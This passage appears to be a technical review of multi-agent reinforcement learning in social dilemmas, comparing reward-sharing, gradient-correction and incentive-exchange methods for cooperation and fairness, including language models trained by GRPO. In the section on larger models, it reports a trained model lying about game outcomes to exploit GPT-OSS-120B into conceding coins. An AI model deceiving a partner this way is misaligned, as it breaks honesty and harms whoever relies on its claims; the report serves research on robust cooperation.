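The uniform altruists earned a lot in total, but a few of them collected most of it. McKee and colleagues relate this to the lazy agent problem, in which some agents stop working on their own task and rely on the shared reward. Most of the altruists had learned to serve the others and picked hardly any apples for themselves, while a minority specialized in accepting the benefits. McKee and colleagues consider this a learning failure, because such an agent keeps the same role no matter who it plays with. The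 median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 versus 15.8 in Harvest, and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup).

They credit the diversity of preferences, but the design does not isolate its effect. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, and no uniform population had that target. At 45°, the only average target that mixed and uniform populations shared, mixing raised the total from 666 to 764 in Harvest and from 1 to 6 in Cleanup. These gains are small compared with the differences between targets. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets was associated with a higher median only in Harvest, and only when the average target was high. A moderate degree of altruism may therefore explain most of the advantage. Testing a uniform population at 75° would show whether it does.

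### Is specialization a problem?

Radke and colleagues treat specialization as a sign that agents have learned useful roles, the opposite of McKee and colleagues' view. Later work suggests that the outcome depends on how many agents take each role and how much work one cleaner can do.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in Cleanup, including a harder version in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. One agent cleaned and the other picked apples in all 10 runs where both learned from their average reward, and in all 10 runs with selfish pairs. Sharing rewards led the cleaner to work more, and the pair's reward per step rose from 0.12 to 0.18.

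Wei and colleagues then added a preference for equality. If an agent expects a return R₁ for itself and R₂ for its partner, it learns from

(0.3 R₁^ρ + 0.7 R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ).

With ρ = 1 this is ordinary reward mixing, and smaller values penalize inequality. For example, when the partner gets 4 and the agent gets nothing, the formula gives 2.8 at ρ = 1 but 0.67 at ρ = 0.2. An even split of 2 each gives 2 in both cases. With ρ = 0.2, both agents cleaned in 9 runs out of 10 in the harder game, and reward per step reached 0.31. The pair cleaned hardly more in total than under plain sharing, but did so more effectively. In the ordinary game, both cleaned in only 6 runs out of 10.

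When the two parts were varied separately, more weight on the partner increased cleaning, and a stronger preference for equality spread the cleaning more evenly without increasing it. Equality collapsed when an agent gave its own reward almost no weight. In Harvest, the equality preference had much less effect than the weight on the partner, probably because agents there earn similar amounts anyway. This comparison used one random seed, so it is weaker evidence.

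### Separate critics for individual and team reward

A mixed reward combines individual and team rewards into one number for the critic to predict, although the two may behave very differently. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) argue that learning then swings between the two objectives, especially if one reward is rare and the other frequent. Their method trains a global critic on the team reward, using all agents' observations and actions, and a local critic on each agent's own reward. It updates each agent's policy with the sum of the two resulting gradients.

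The researchers tested split critics on four simulated bodyguards who had to shield a person from bystanders while keeping a polite distance. In a shopping-mall scenario, a single critic trained on the mixed reward gave a team score of −7.59, and the best split version raised it to −4.87. But that version also included two general improvements to the learning algorithm. Without them, splitting the critics gave −6.27, about half the gain. The split helped the individual objective more, improving its score from −1.44 to −0.30.

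Sheikh and Bölöni count it as an advantage that their method has no team weight to tune. But adding the two gradients weights the two rewards equally, on whatever scale the designer measured them, because the sum of the gradients is the gradient of the summed returns. The separate critics can make learning steadier, but they do not change the trade-off in a social dilemma. Agents also have little to gain from free-riding in the bodyguard task, so it does not show how the method would perform in Cleanup.

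### Altruistic gradient adjustment

Li and colleagues go beyond adding the gradients. In altruistic gradient adjustment, the update direction is

G_team + λ(G_own + H G_team),

where G_own is the gradient of the agent's own loss, G_team is the gradient of the collective loss, and H contains the second derivatives of the collective loss. A loss is something to minimize, so learning moves against this direction. The term H G_team shows how the size of the collective gradient changes as the parameters move, which helps to tell a stable optimum from an unstable one. The algorithm chooses the sign of λ by a test on these quantities. Li and colleagues proved that, near a resting point of the collective objective, the correct sign turns the update towards the point if it is stable and away from it if it is unstable.

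That result concerns the direction of an update and does not guarantee that any agent's return rises. At a collective optimum where G_team is zero, the update reduces to λ G_own. Learning stops there only if the agents' own gradients are also zero, and in a social dilemma they usually are not. When λ is negative, the update pushes an agent against its own interests.

In experiments with five agents and three seeds, the method earned about 56% more in Cleanup than the next best method, which added social welfare to each agent's reward. Equality was 0.96, compared with 0.95 for that method and 0.84 for selfish agents. Part of this may come from the objective, because the collective loss that Li and colleagues used for their own method in these games included a term for equality as well as total reward. In their timing test on a simple public goods game, each update took 2.7 times as long as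 an ordinary one, but the method needed far fewer updates.

### Removing the conflict between gradients

Kim and Sycara's method adds the two gradients with fixed weights unless they conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative. Here G_own and G_team are the gradients of returns, so learning follows them upwards. In a conflict, an agent that earns less than the average uses the update

G_own − (G_own · G_team / |G_team|²) G_team.

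This removes the part of G_own that points against the team's gradient. If the agent earns more than the average, the two gradients swap places in the formula.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with G_own = (4, 1) and G_team = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −3, so they conflict. Following their plain average, (1.5, 1), would lower the team's return. For an agent earning less than the average, the method gives (2.5, 2.5), which raises the agent's own return and leaves the team's unchanged to a first approximation. For an agent earning more, it gives about (−0.29, 1.18), which raises the team's return and leaves the agent's own unchanged, again to a first approximation.

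Kim and Sycara's first theorem states that if both returns are smooth functions of the parameters and the steps are small enough, neither return ever falls. The proof supports a slightly weaker claim. It shows that the update is at right angles to the gradient of the protected return, which rules out a fall in proportion to the step size but allows one in proportion to its square. For example, let the team's return be x − y² and the agent's be y − x − 1. At (0, 0) the agent earns less, the gradients conflict, and the method moves along y. A step of length s then lowers the team's return by s², however small s is.

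The theorem also assumes that one agent updates while the others' policies stay fixed. When all agents update at once, each avoids lowering the average return and its own return, but may lower the returns of the others. To a first approximation, the average still cannot fall, but an individual agent's return can.

The second theorem, on fairness, states that the gap between an agent's return and the average shrinks to zero, so all agents using the method end up with equal returns. It assumes that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and stay small relative to the gap, and that conflicts keep recurring as long as a gap remains. Each conflict then narrows the gap, since the lower return rises while the higher one stays level. The proof also requires that conflicts take up enough of the training and that the corrected gradient never becomes vanishingly small, but neither follows from the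 stated assumptions. Kim and Sycara acknowledge that conflicts may not recur in practice. Equal returns can also be low, as they are when all agents on the lattice defect.

The corrected gradient also vanishes in the lattice game. For a single round with r between 1 and 5, any change that makes an agent more likely to cooperate lowers its own payoff and raises the average, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Removing the conflicting part leaves zero, so apart from noise the cooperation rate would stay where it started. The method works only if agents can improve one return without harming the other. In a game like Cleanup they can do this in many ways, such as by learning a shorter route to the apples.

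### Results for welfare and fairness

Kim and Sycara trained four PPO agents from unequal starting positions, using four random seeds. In Cleanup, two agents started near the river and two near the orchard. In Harvest, two started near the apples and two farther away. The table gives the Gini coefficient of the agents' own rewards, which is 0 if all earn the same and 0.75 if one of the four earns everything.

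| Method | Gini, Cleanup | Gini, Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward only | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Own reward only | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Fixed weighted sum of gradients | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| Altruistic gradient adjustment | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| Kim and Sycara's method | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, the method matched the mean return of agents trained only on the average reward, and it did better for the worst-off agent. The average-reward agents had learned an extreme division of labour, in which one agent took nearly all the apples and another mostly cleaned. In Harvest, the method did best both on mean return and for the worst-off agent.

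Much of the improvement in Cleanup did not depend on the treatment of conflicts. The fixed weighted sum accounts for 87% of the fall in the Gini coefficient from 0.558 to 0.223, compared with about 40% of the fall in Harvest. A low Gini coefficient can accompany poor results. In Harvest, agents with a built-in dislike of unequal rewards had the lowest coefficient, 0.087, but earned little.

The two papers report conflicting results for altruistic gradient adjustment. It was clearly the best method in Li and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, but Kim and Sycara found that it failed to learn the game properly. The two studies used different starting positions, numbers of agents and definitions of the collective objective, and no experiment has isolated the effect of each difference.

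### How much sharing works best?

Moving away from pure selfishness helped in nearly all these experiments. Selfish agents leave the river dirty because nothing in their reward connects cleaning with the apples that others pick. The problem persists in much more capable systems. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier AI models on new versions of both games and found that none fully resolved either dilemma. The models saw only their own apples, tended to credit their success to picking, and kept relying on others to clean.

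The experiments also roughly agree on how much weight to give the team term. Their weights look different but are comparable when expressed as the value an agent places on its own apple relative to another agent's, with a ratio of 1 meaning full sharing.

| Game and study | Agents | Ratio | What the ratio stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, credo experiments | 6 | 2.5 | one of the best settings tried |
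| Clean Up, Willis and colleagues | 7 | 2 to 2.5 | least sharing that came close to the best total |
| Harvest, Kim and Sycara | 4 | 2 to 2.7 | best balance of reward and fairness |
| Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues | 7 | 2.5 to 3 | least sharing that came close to the best total |

The agreement may be partly luck, since each study tried only a few settings and the studies used different criteria. It also does not extend to every kind of team term. In Wei and colleagues' study, pairs did best when each agent gave its partner's reward more than twice the weight of its own, but the formula also penalized inequality, and an agent with only one partner faces less noise when learning.

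Sharing beyond this range slows learning most when an agent's own actions have little effect on the rewards it receives. Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. The risk grows with the number of agents that share, which is why, in Cleanup, sharing within a pair worked about as well as partial sharing among all six agents.

### Who bears the cost?

The agents that clean collect few apples, and some measures of fairness don't reflect this. Radke and colleagues calculate equality after sharing, so full sharing scores 1 by definition, even though two agents picked about 700 apples each and four picked almost none. Calculated from the apples each agent picked, equality is about 0.33. With a little self-interest, four agents picked and two cleaned, which raised this equality to about 0.67 and also increased the total number of apples. Kim and Sycara measure fairness in the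 agents' own rewards for this reason. If the sharing exists only in the training signal, the cleaners never receive any of the apples that their work produced.

The burden can also fall on a whole team. Radke and colleagues found that with three teams of two, one team picked apples while each of the others supplied a cleaner. The agents earned about as much in total as they did in two teams of three, but the earnings were less equal.

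Making rewards equal can also lower the total, as a coin-collecting game from Kim and Sycara shows. One agent is green and the other red, and 15 out of 16 coins are green. An agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The total is highest, at 1 point per coin, when each agent takes only its own colour, and green then earns 15 times as much as red. For the two to earn equal amounts, red would have to take about 23% of the green coins. Each agent would then average 0.28 points per coin, and the total would fall by 44%, with only green worse off. Kim and Sycara's method brought the two agents to nearly identical returns in this game.

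La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, found a similar trade-off when they added a fairness penalty to PPO. The penalty reduced disparities between groups of agents in a resource-collecting game and a hospital simulation, but it also lowered efficiency.

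## Does the cooperation last when partners or payoffs change?

A team term gives agents a reason to cooperate only while they are learning from it, and it does little to protect them from a partner that learns only from its own payoff. In one test, language models trained on summed rewards earned 49.9 per round with each other but only 17.5 against selfish models. Models that learned to make their cooperation depend on their partner's behaviour earned 26.2 against selfish ones. Changing the size of the payoffs harms cooperation less, as long as the incentives change with them.

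### A selfish agent among cooperators

Yang and colleagues included no independently selfish agents on the lattice when they tested TUC-PPO, although they claim it has "greater stability against invasion by defectors". All the agents share one network and one mixed reward, and the starting layouts fix only their first actions.

Suppose r = 3.5 and everyone cooperates, so each agent earns 12.5. An agent then joins with its own network and learns only from its own payoff. It earns 14 by defecting, 1.5 more than by cooperating, so it learns to defect. The twelve agents that share groups with it lose a total of 14. A TUC-PPO agent in the same position has no reason to defect, because at w = 0.5 its mixed reward would fall from 7.5 to 7. Universal cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only for agents that learn from the mixed reward.

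The neighbours could make defecting unprofitable by defecting in return. Each neighbour that stops contributing lowers the selfish agent's payoff by 1.4, so two of them would more than cancel its gain of 1.5. But the mixed reward discourages this, because a neighbour with three remaining cooperators around it still gets 0.15 more by cooperating. This stops defection from spreading beyond the selfish agent, but also leaves that agent free to exploit its neighbours.

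With several selfish agents, the outcome depends on where they are, because a TUC-PPO agent with only two cooperating neighbours does better by defecting. If TUC-PPO agents respond to their neighbours in this way, defection does not spread from a solid square of 400 selfish agents, since each agent bordering the square has only one defecting neighbour. But 200 selfish agents on a diagonal line, 0.5% of the population, would cause defection to spread across the whole lattice. Every agent beside the line has two defecting neighbours and switches to defecting, which gives agents in the next diagonal row two defecting neighbours as well. If the TUC-PPO agents instead all cooperate with the same probability, their cooperation can survive until about 36% of the population is selfish. Yang and colleagues' experiments do not show which description is closer to what the network learns.

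### Removing the team term

If the designers remove the team term and the agents keep learning, the cooperation margin returns to r − 5, so universal cooperation is no longer an equilibrium of a single round when r is below 5.

The collapse may take a long time to start, because agents that almost never defect rarely discover that defecting earns more reward. In Russell and colleagues' equation for the simplest policy-gradient rule, a population that cooperates 99.9% of the time takes about nine times as long to fall to 50% as one that cooperates 99% of the time. Removing the term also raises each cooperator's reward from 7.5 to 12.5. Until the critic adjusts, the reward for cooperating exceeds its estimate, which could reinforce cooperation for a while.

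A population could keep cooperating for thousands of iterations after the team term is removed, even if its cooperation isn't stable. A convincing test would make a small share of actions random, so that agents regularly experience the payoff from defecting. If the agents stop learning when the term is removed, their policies stay the same, but a selfish newcomer can still exploit them.

### A head start in an easier game

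Yang and colleagues tested cooperative agents after the agents' own payoffs stopped supporting cooperation. Using PPO-ACT, the predecessor of TUC-PPO, they trained the network for 1,000 iterations at r = 5, then lowered r and continued for 9,000 more. They reset the agents' actions at the switch but kept the trained network.

The method adds no incentive to the agents' own payoffs. The abstract describes the results as support for the idea that punishment promotes cooperation, but the algorithm contains no punishment. Cooperation is helped only in the first phase, when r = 5 and contributing doesn't reduce the contributor's payoff. After the switch to r = 4, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 per round, and the agents face the same situation as a TUC-PPO population whose team term has been removed.

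In a demonstration at r = 4, 96.3% of agents cooperated in the first iteration after the switch, and all of them did from the second onwards. With plain PPO at the same r, all agents were defecting within 10 iterations. At r = 3, the PPO-ACT agents all cooperated in iterations 2 to 5, but cooperation then declined unevenly and had disappeared by iteration 27.

The repeated runs do not support such a sharp difference between the two settings. Each run ended at either 0% or 100% cooperation, so the reported intervals again show how many of the 50 runs succeeded.

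| r in the second phase | 95% interval for the mean cooperation rate | Runs ending in full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.48–0.76 | 31 of 50 |
| 3.2 | 0.26–0.54 | 20 of 50 |
| 3.4 | 0.64–0.88 | 38 of 50 |
| 3.6 | 0.42–0.70 | 28 of 50 |
| 4.0 | 0.66–0.90 | 39 of 50 |
| 4.4 | 0.71–0.93 | 41 of 50 |
| 4.7 | 0.84–1.00 | 46 of 50 |

At r = 3, most runs ended in full cooperation, so the collapse in the demonstration was the less common result. Yang and colleagues describe the cooperation rate as rising smoothly with r, but it jumps up and down below r = 4. Across the ten settings from 3.0 to 3.9, 57% of runs succeeded, which is close to plain PPO's roughly even split at r = 5. The second phase may therefore mostly preserve whatever the first phase produced. This cannot be the whole explanation, because all 50 runs cooperated at r = 4.9, where about half should have been defecting when the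 first phase ended.

Another result suggests that cooperation lasts partly because agents stop trying other actions. Yang and colleagues lowered the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001 for the second phase, and found that higher values made full cooperation harder to reach. They attribute this to exploration disrupting the learned strategies. Exploration would also let agents discover that defecting earns a higher reward.

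A head start should work better with TUC-PPO's mixed reward, under which universal cooperation remains an equilibrium down to r ≈ 2.8. A population that learned to cooperate at r = 3.7 should therefore keep cooperating if r falls to 3.0, even though every TUC-PPO run that began at 3.0 ended in defection. Below 2.8, cooperation should eventually collapse.

### When payoffs change scale

Payoffs can also change without altering the dilemma, for example if every reward becomes ten times larger. A fixed incentive then loses most of its effect. If MAPPO-LCR's payment stays at b = 3, the predicted switch rises from r = 4.25 to r = 4.93. TUC-PPO's mixed reward avoids this problem if its team utility grows with the payoffs, though the method's threshold τ would still need adjusting.

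Altmann and colleagues study the same weakness in peer incentivization, where agents reward or penalize one another. One such method, MATE, has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In a two-player game, each agent gains two tokens if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector loses one token and the cooperator gains one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. Tokens worth 1 are just large enough to make cooperating never worse than defecting. Against a cooperator, cooperating then gives 1 and defecting gives −1, while against a defector both actions give −2. If the game's payoffs grow tenfold and tokens are still worth 1, cooperating against a cooperator gives −8 and defecting gives −1, so defecting is dominant again.

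### Exchanging reward differences

Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, in which the incentives come from differences between agents' rewards and so grow and shrink with them. After each step, the exchange works as follows:

1. An agent whose outcome was at least as good as its critic expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current training period and sends back the difference.
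3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. A neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own.

Suppose one agent keeps exploiting another in the prisoner's dilemma. The defector sends its reward of 0. The cooperator has averaged −3 and returns −3 − 0 = −3. The defector then learns from a reward of −3 and the cooperator from a reward of 0. This swap in payoffs makes cooperating better by 2 points whatever the other player does. Multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies this advantage by ten, and adding a constant to them leaves it unchanged.

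The proof that cooperation is dominant assumes that the exploited agent's average has already fallen to its worst payoff. If the agents have long cooperated, that average is close to −1. A single defection then returns a difference of about −1, and the defector learns from a reward of about −1, the same as for cooperating. DRIVE therefore removes the gain from an occasional defection, but clearly penalizes the defector only if the exploitation continues.

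Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and a version of Harvest with twelve. They used four schedules for changing the rewards over 4,000 training periods:

- a steady rise to five times the original size;
- a decay to about 2% of it;
- a start at ten times the original size, with a further step up every 1,000 periods;
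- a shrinking wave that brings the rewards close to zero three times.

With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well in the coin and Harvest games. With changing rewards, DRIVE learned almost as it had with constant rewards under the first three schedules. Under the wave schedule, cooperation dipped when the rewards nearly vanished, then recovered. MATE maintained its performance only in Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and in some other cases did worse than agents without incentives. LIO, which learns its incentives, maintained its performance in the four-agent coin game but deteriorated elsewhere.

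MATE failed when rewards grew because its tokens were too small. Its failure when rewards decayed needs another explanation, since the tokens then exceed the required minimum by a growing margin. Tokens that are large relative to the game's own rewards may lead agents to learn to collect tokens more than to play well.

Every schedule applied the same change to all agents and kept the order of the payoffs. The results therefore do not cover a fault that affects only one agent's rewards, or a fall in r that makes cooperation less worthwhile.

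A selfish newcomer can also exploit DRIVE. If a defector does not send its reward, it receives no penalty and keeps its payoff of 0, while the cooperator keeps −3. Altmann and colleagues argue that silence brings no stable advantage because the silent agent gives up the benefits of the exchange, but in their two-player example a defector gains nothing by sending a message. A false reply can also penalize an agent that did nothing wrong. Even with honest messages, the exchange changes only the rewards agents learn from, so an agent that ignores the adjustment still earns the game's full payoff for defecting.

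### Language models trained on summed rewards

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether prior training on human writing keeps language models from learning to defect. They fine-tuned several open models on three two-player games. Each model played against copies of itself and learned from its own reward through a multi-agent form of GRPO. All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games, even when they had started out fairly cooperative.

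In Trust-and-Split, the most demanding game, two players divide ten coins each round. Each has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange one message each and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests. The best joint strategy is to be honest and give all the coins to the player who values them more, which earns each player 50 per round on average. If both always ask for all ten, each averages 27.5.

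Piche and colleagues trained one set of models on their own rewards, a second on the sum of both players' rewards, and a third with Advantage Alignment, a method that makes cooperation conditional. Training on the sum is equivalent to using a welfare weight so large that only the total matters. All three sets started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with eight runs each. The table shows the average reward per round for the model in the left column.

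| Model | Against its own kind | Against selfish models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

The models trained on summed rewards came close to the maximum when paired with each other. Selfish models paired with these cooperators earned 50.6, barely more than a cooperator earns with another cooperator, but the cooperators' reward fell by almost two thirds, to 17.5. A cooperator that always asked for all the coins when it had the winning hand, and none otherwise, would earn 25 against a greedy partner. The cooperators earned less than that, so they probably sometimes gave up coins they valued more than their partner did.

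Larger models could be exploited too. Piche and colleagues trained a selfish 7-billion-parameter model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, which they set to use little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit it. In some rounds, the smaller model falsely claimed that its scissors beat the larger model's rock and said the larger model should therefore ask for less. The larger model accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

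### Making cooperation conditional

Advantage Alignment changes how much weight an agent gives to its partner's interests as the game goes on. In place of its own advantage A₁, the agent's update uses

A₁ + βγ × A₂ × (discounted sum of its own earlier advantages),

where A₂ is the partner's advantage in the same step, β sets the strength of the new term and γ is the discount factor. If the game has gone better than expected for the agent, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that help the partner. If it has gone worse, the sum is negative and training favours actions that hurt the partner.

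For example, suppose an action costs the agent 1 and helps the partner by 3, and βγ = 0.5. After a good spell with a sum of +2, the total is −1 + 3 = 2, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action. After a bad spell with a sum of −2, the total is −1 − 3 = −4, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat it. A team term with a fixed weight would favour the action equally in both cases.

In Trust-and-Split, the resulting models earned only a little less than their selfish partners, 26.2 to 30.0. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they lost only the first round to a partner that always defected, then defected too. But they were not entirely fair to models trained on summed rewards, earning 44.9 to their partners' 37.1.

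This protection lowers earnings when all partners are cooperative. On the reported averages, conditional models earn more than models trained on summed rewards only if at least about half of their partners are selfish and the rest are of their own kind. Part of the loss comes from unreliable training, since two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 with their own kind, the other six averaged about 46, which also fits the reported spread. The models that learned successfully would then come out ahead once more than about 30% of their partners were selfish.

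Conditional cooperation also changes what a selfish newcomer learns. When Piche and colleagues trained new selfish models against fixed Advantage Alignment models, the newcomers could not exploit them and learned to cooperate. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, found that selfish learning was unstable in most classical two-player repeated games when evolution could change the learning rules, and that selection favoured learners with social preferences.

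Experience with different partners during training also mattered. In a simpler division game without messages, models trained with the full method earned 111 per round. When they trained only against their latest versions, they earned 83, about as much as greedy models. Asking an untrained model to reciprocate produced robust cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two division games.

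The method has limits that matter for larger groups. It requires access to the partner's advantages during training, though not afterwards, and Piche and colleagues tested it only with two players. Retaliation is also harder to direct at a selfish agent on the lattice. If a neighbour retaliates by withholding its contribution at r = 3.5, the selfish agent loses 1.4, but eleven other agents lose a total of 12.6. The method also failed on a second family of models, where all three runs with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 broke down after about 400 training steps and produced malformed text.

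### Does the training carry over to other situations?

Some researchers replace summed rewards with explicit moral ones. A utilitarian reward depends on an action's consequences for everyone, while a deontological reward depends on whether the action follows a rule. Both can be used to train agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The training game seems to affect whether models apply what they learn to other settings. *Pedagogical Games* reports that fine-tuning a language model with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the model trained on repeated public goods games, not on two-player games of reciprocity. The difficulty of the games also had to match the model's ability.

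*MoralReason* (2025) reports that training with GRPO on written moral dilemmas raised alignment scores on dilemmas unlike those in training. The utilitarian alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.657 in a separately trained model. These scores measure how a model responds to a dilemma, so they do not show whether it would resist a partner trying to exploit it.

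Starting with easier games seems to help PPO-ACT, but it does not always help language models. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) took agents through a series of increasingly complex games, and the agents' payoffs in a repeated public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4%. In a different game, a four-player stag hunt, letting agents send each other a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%.
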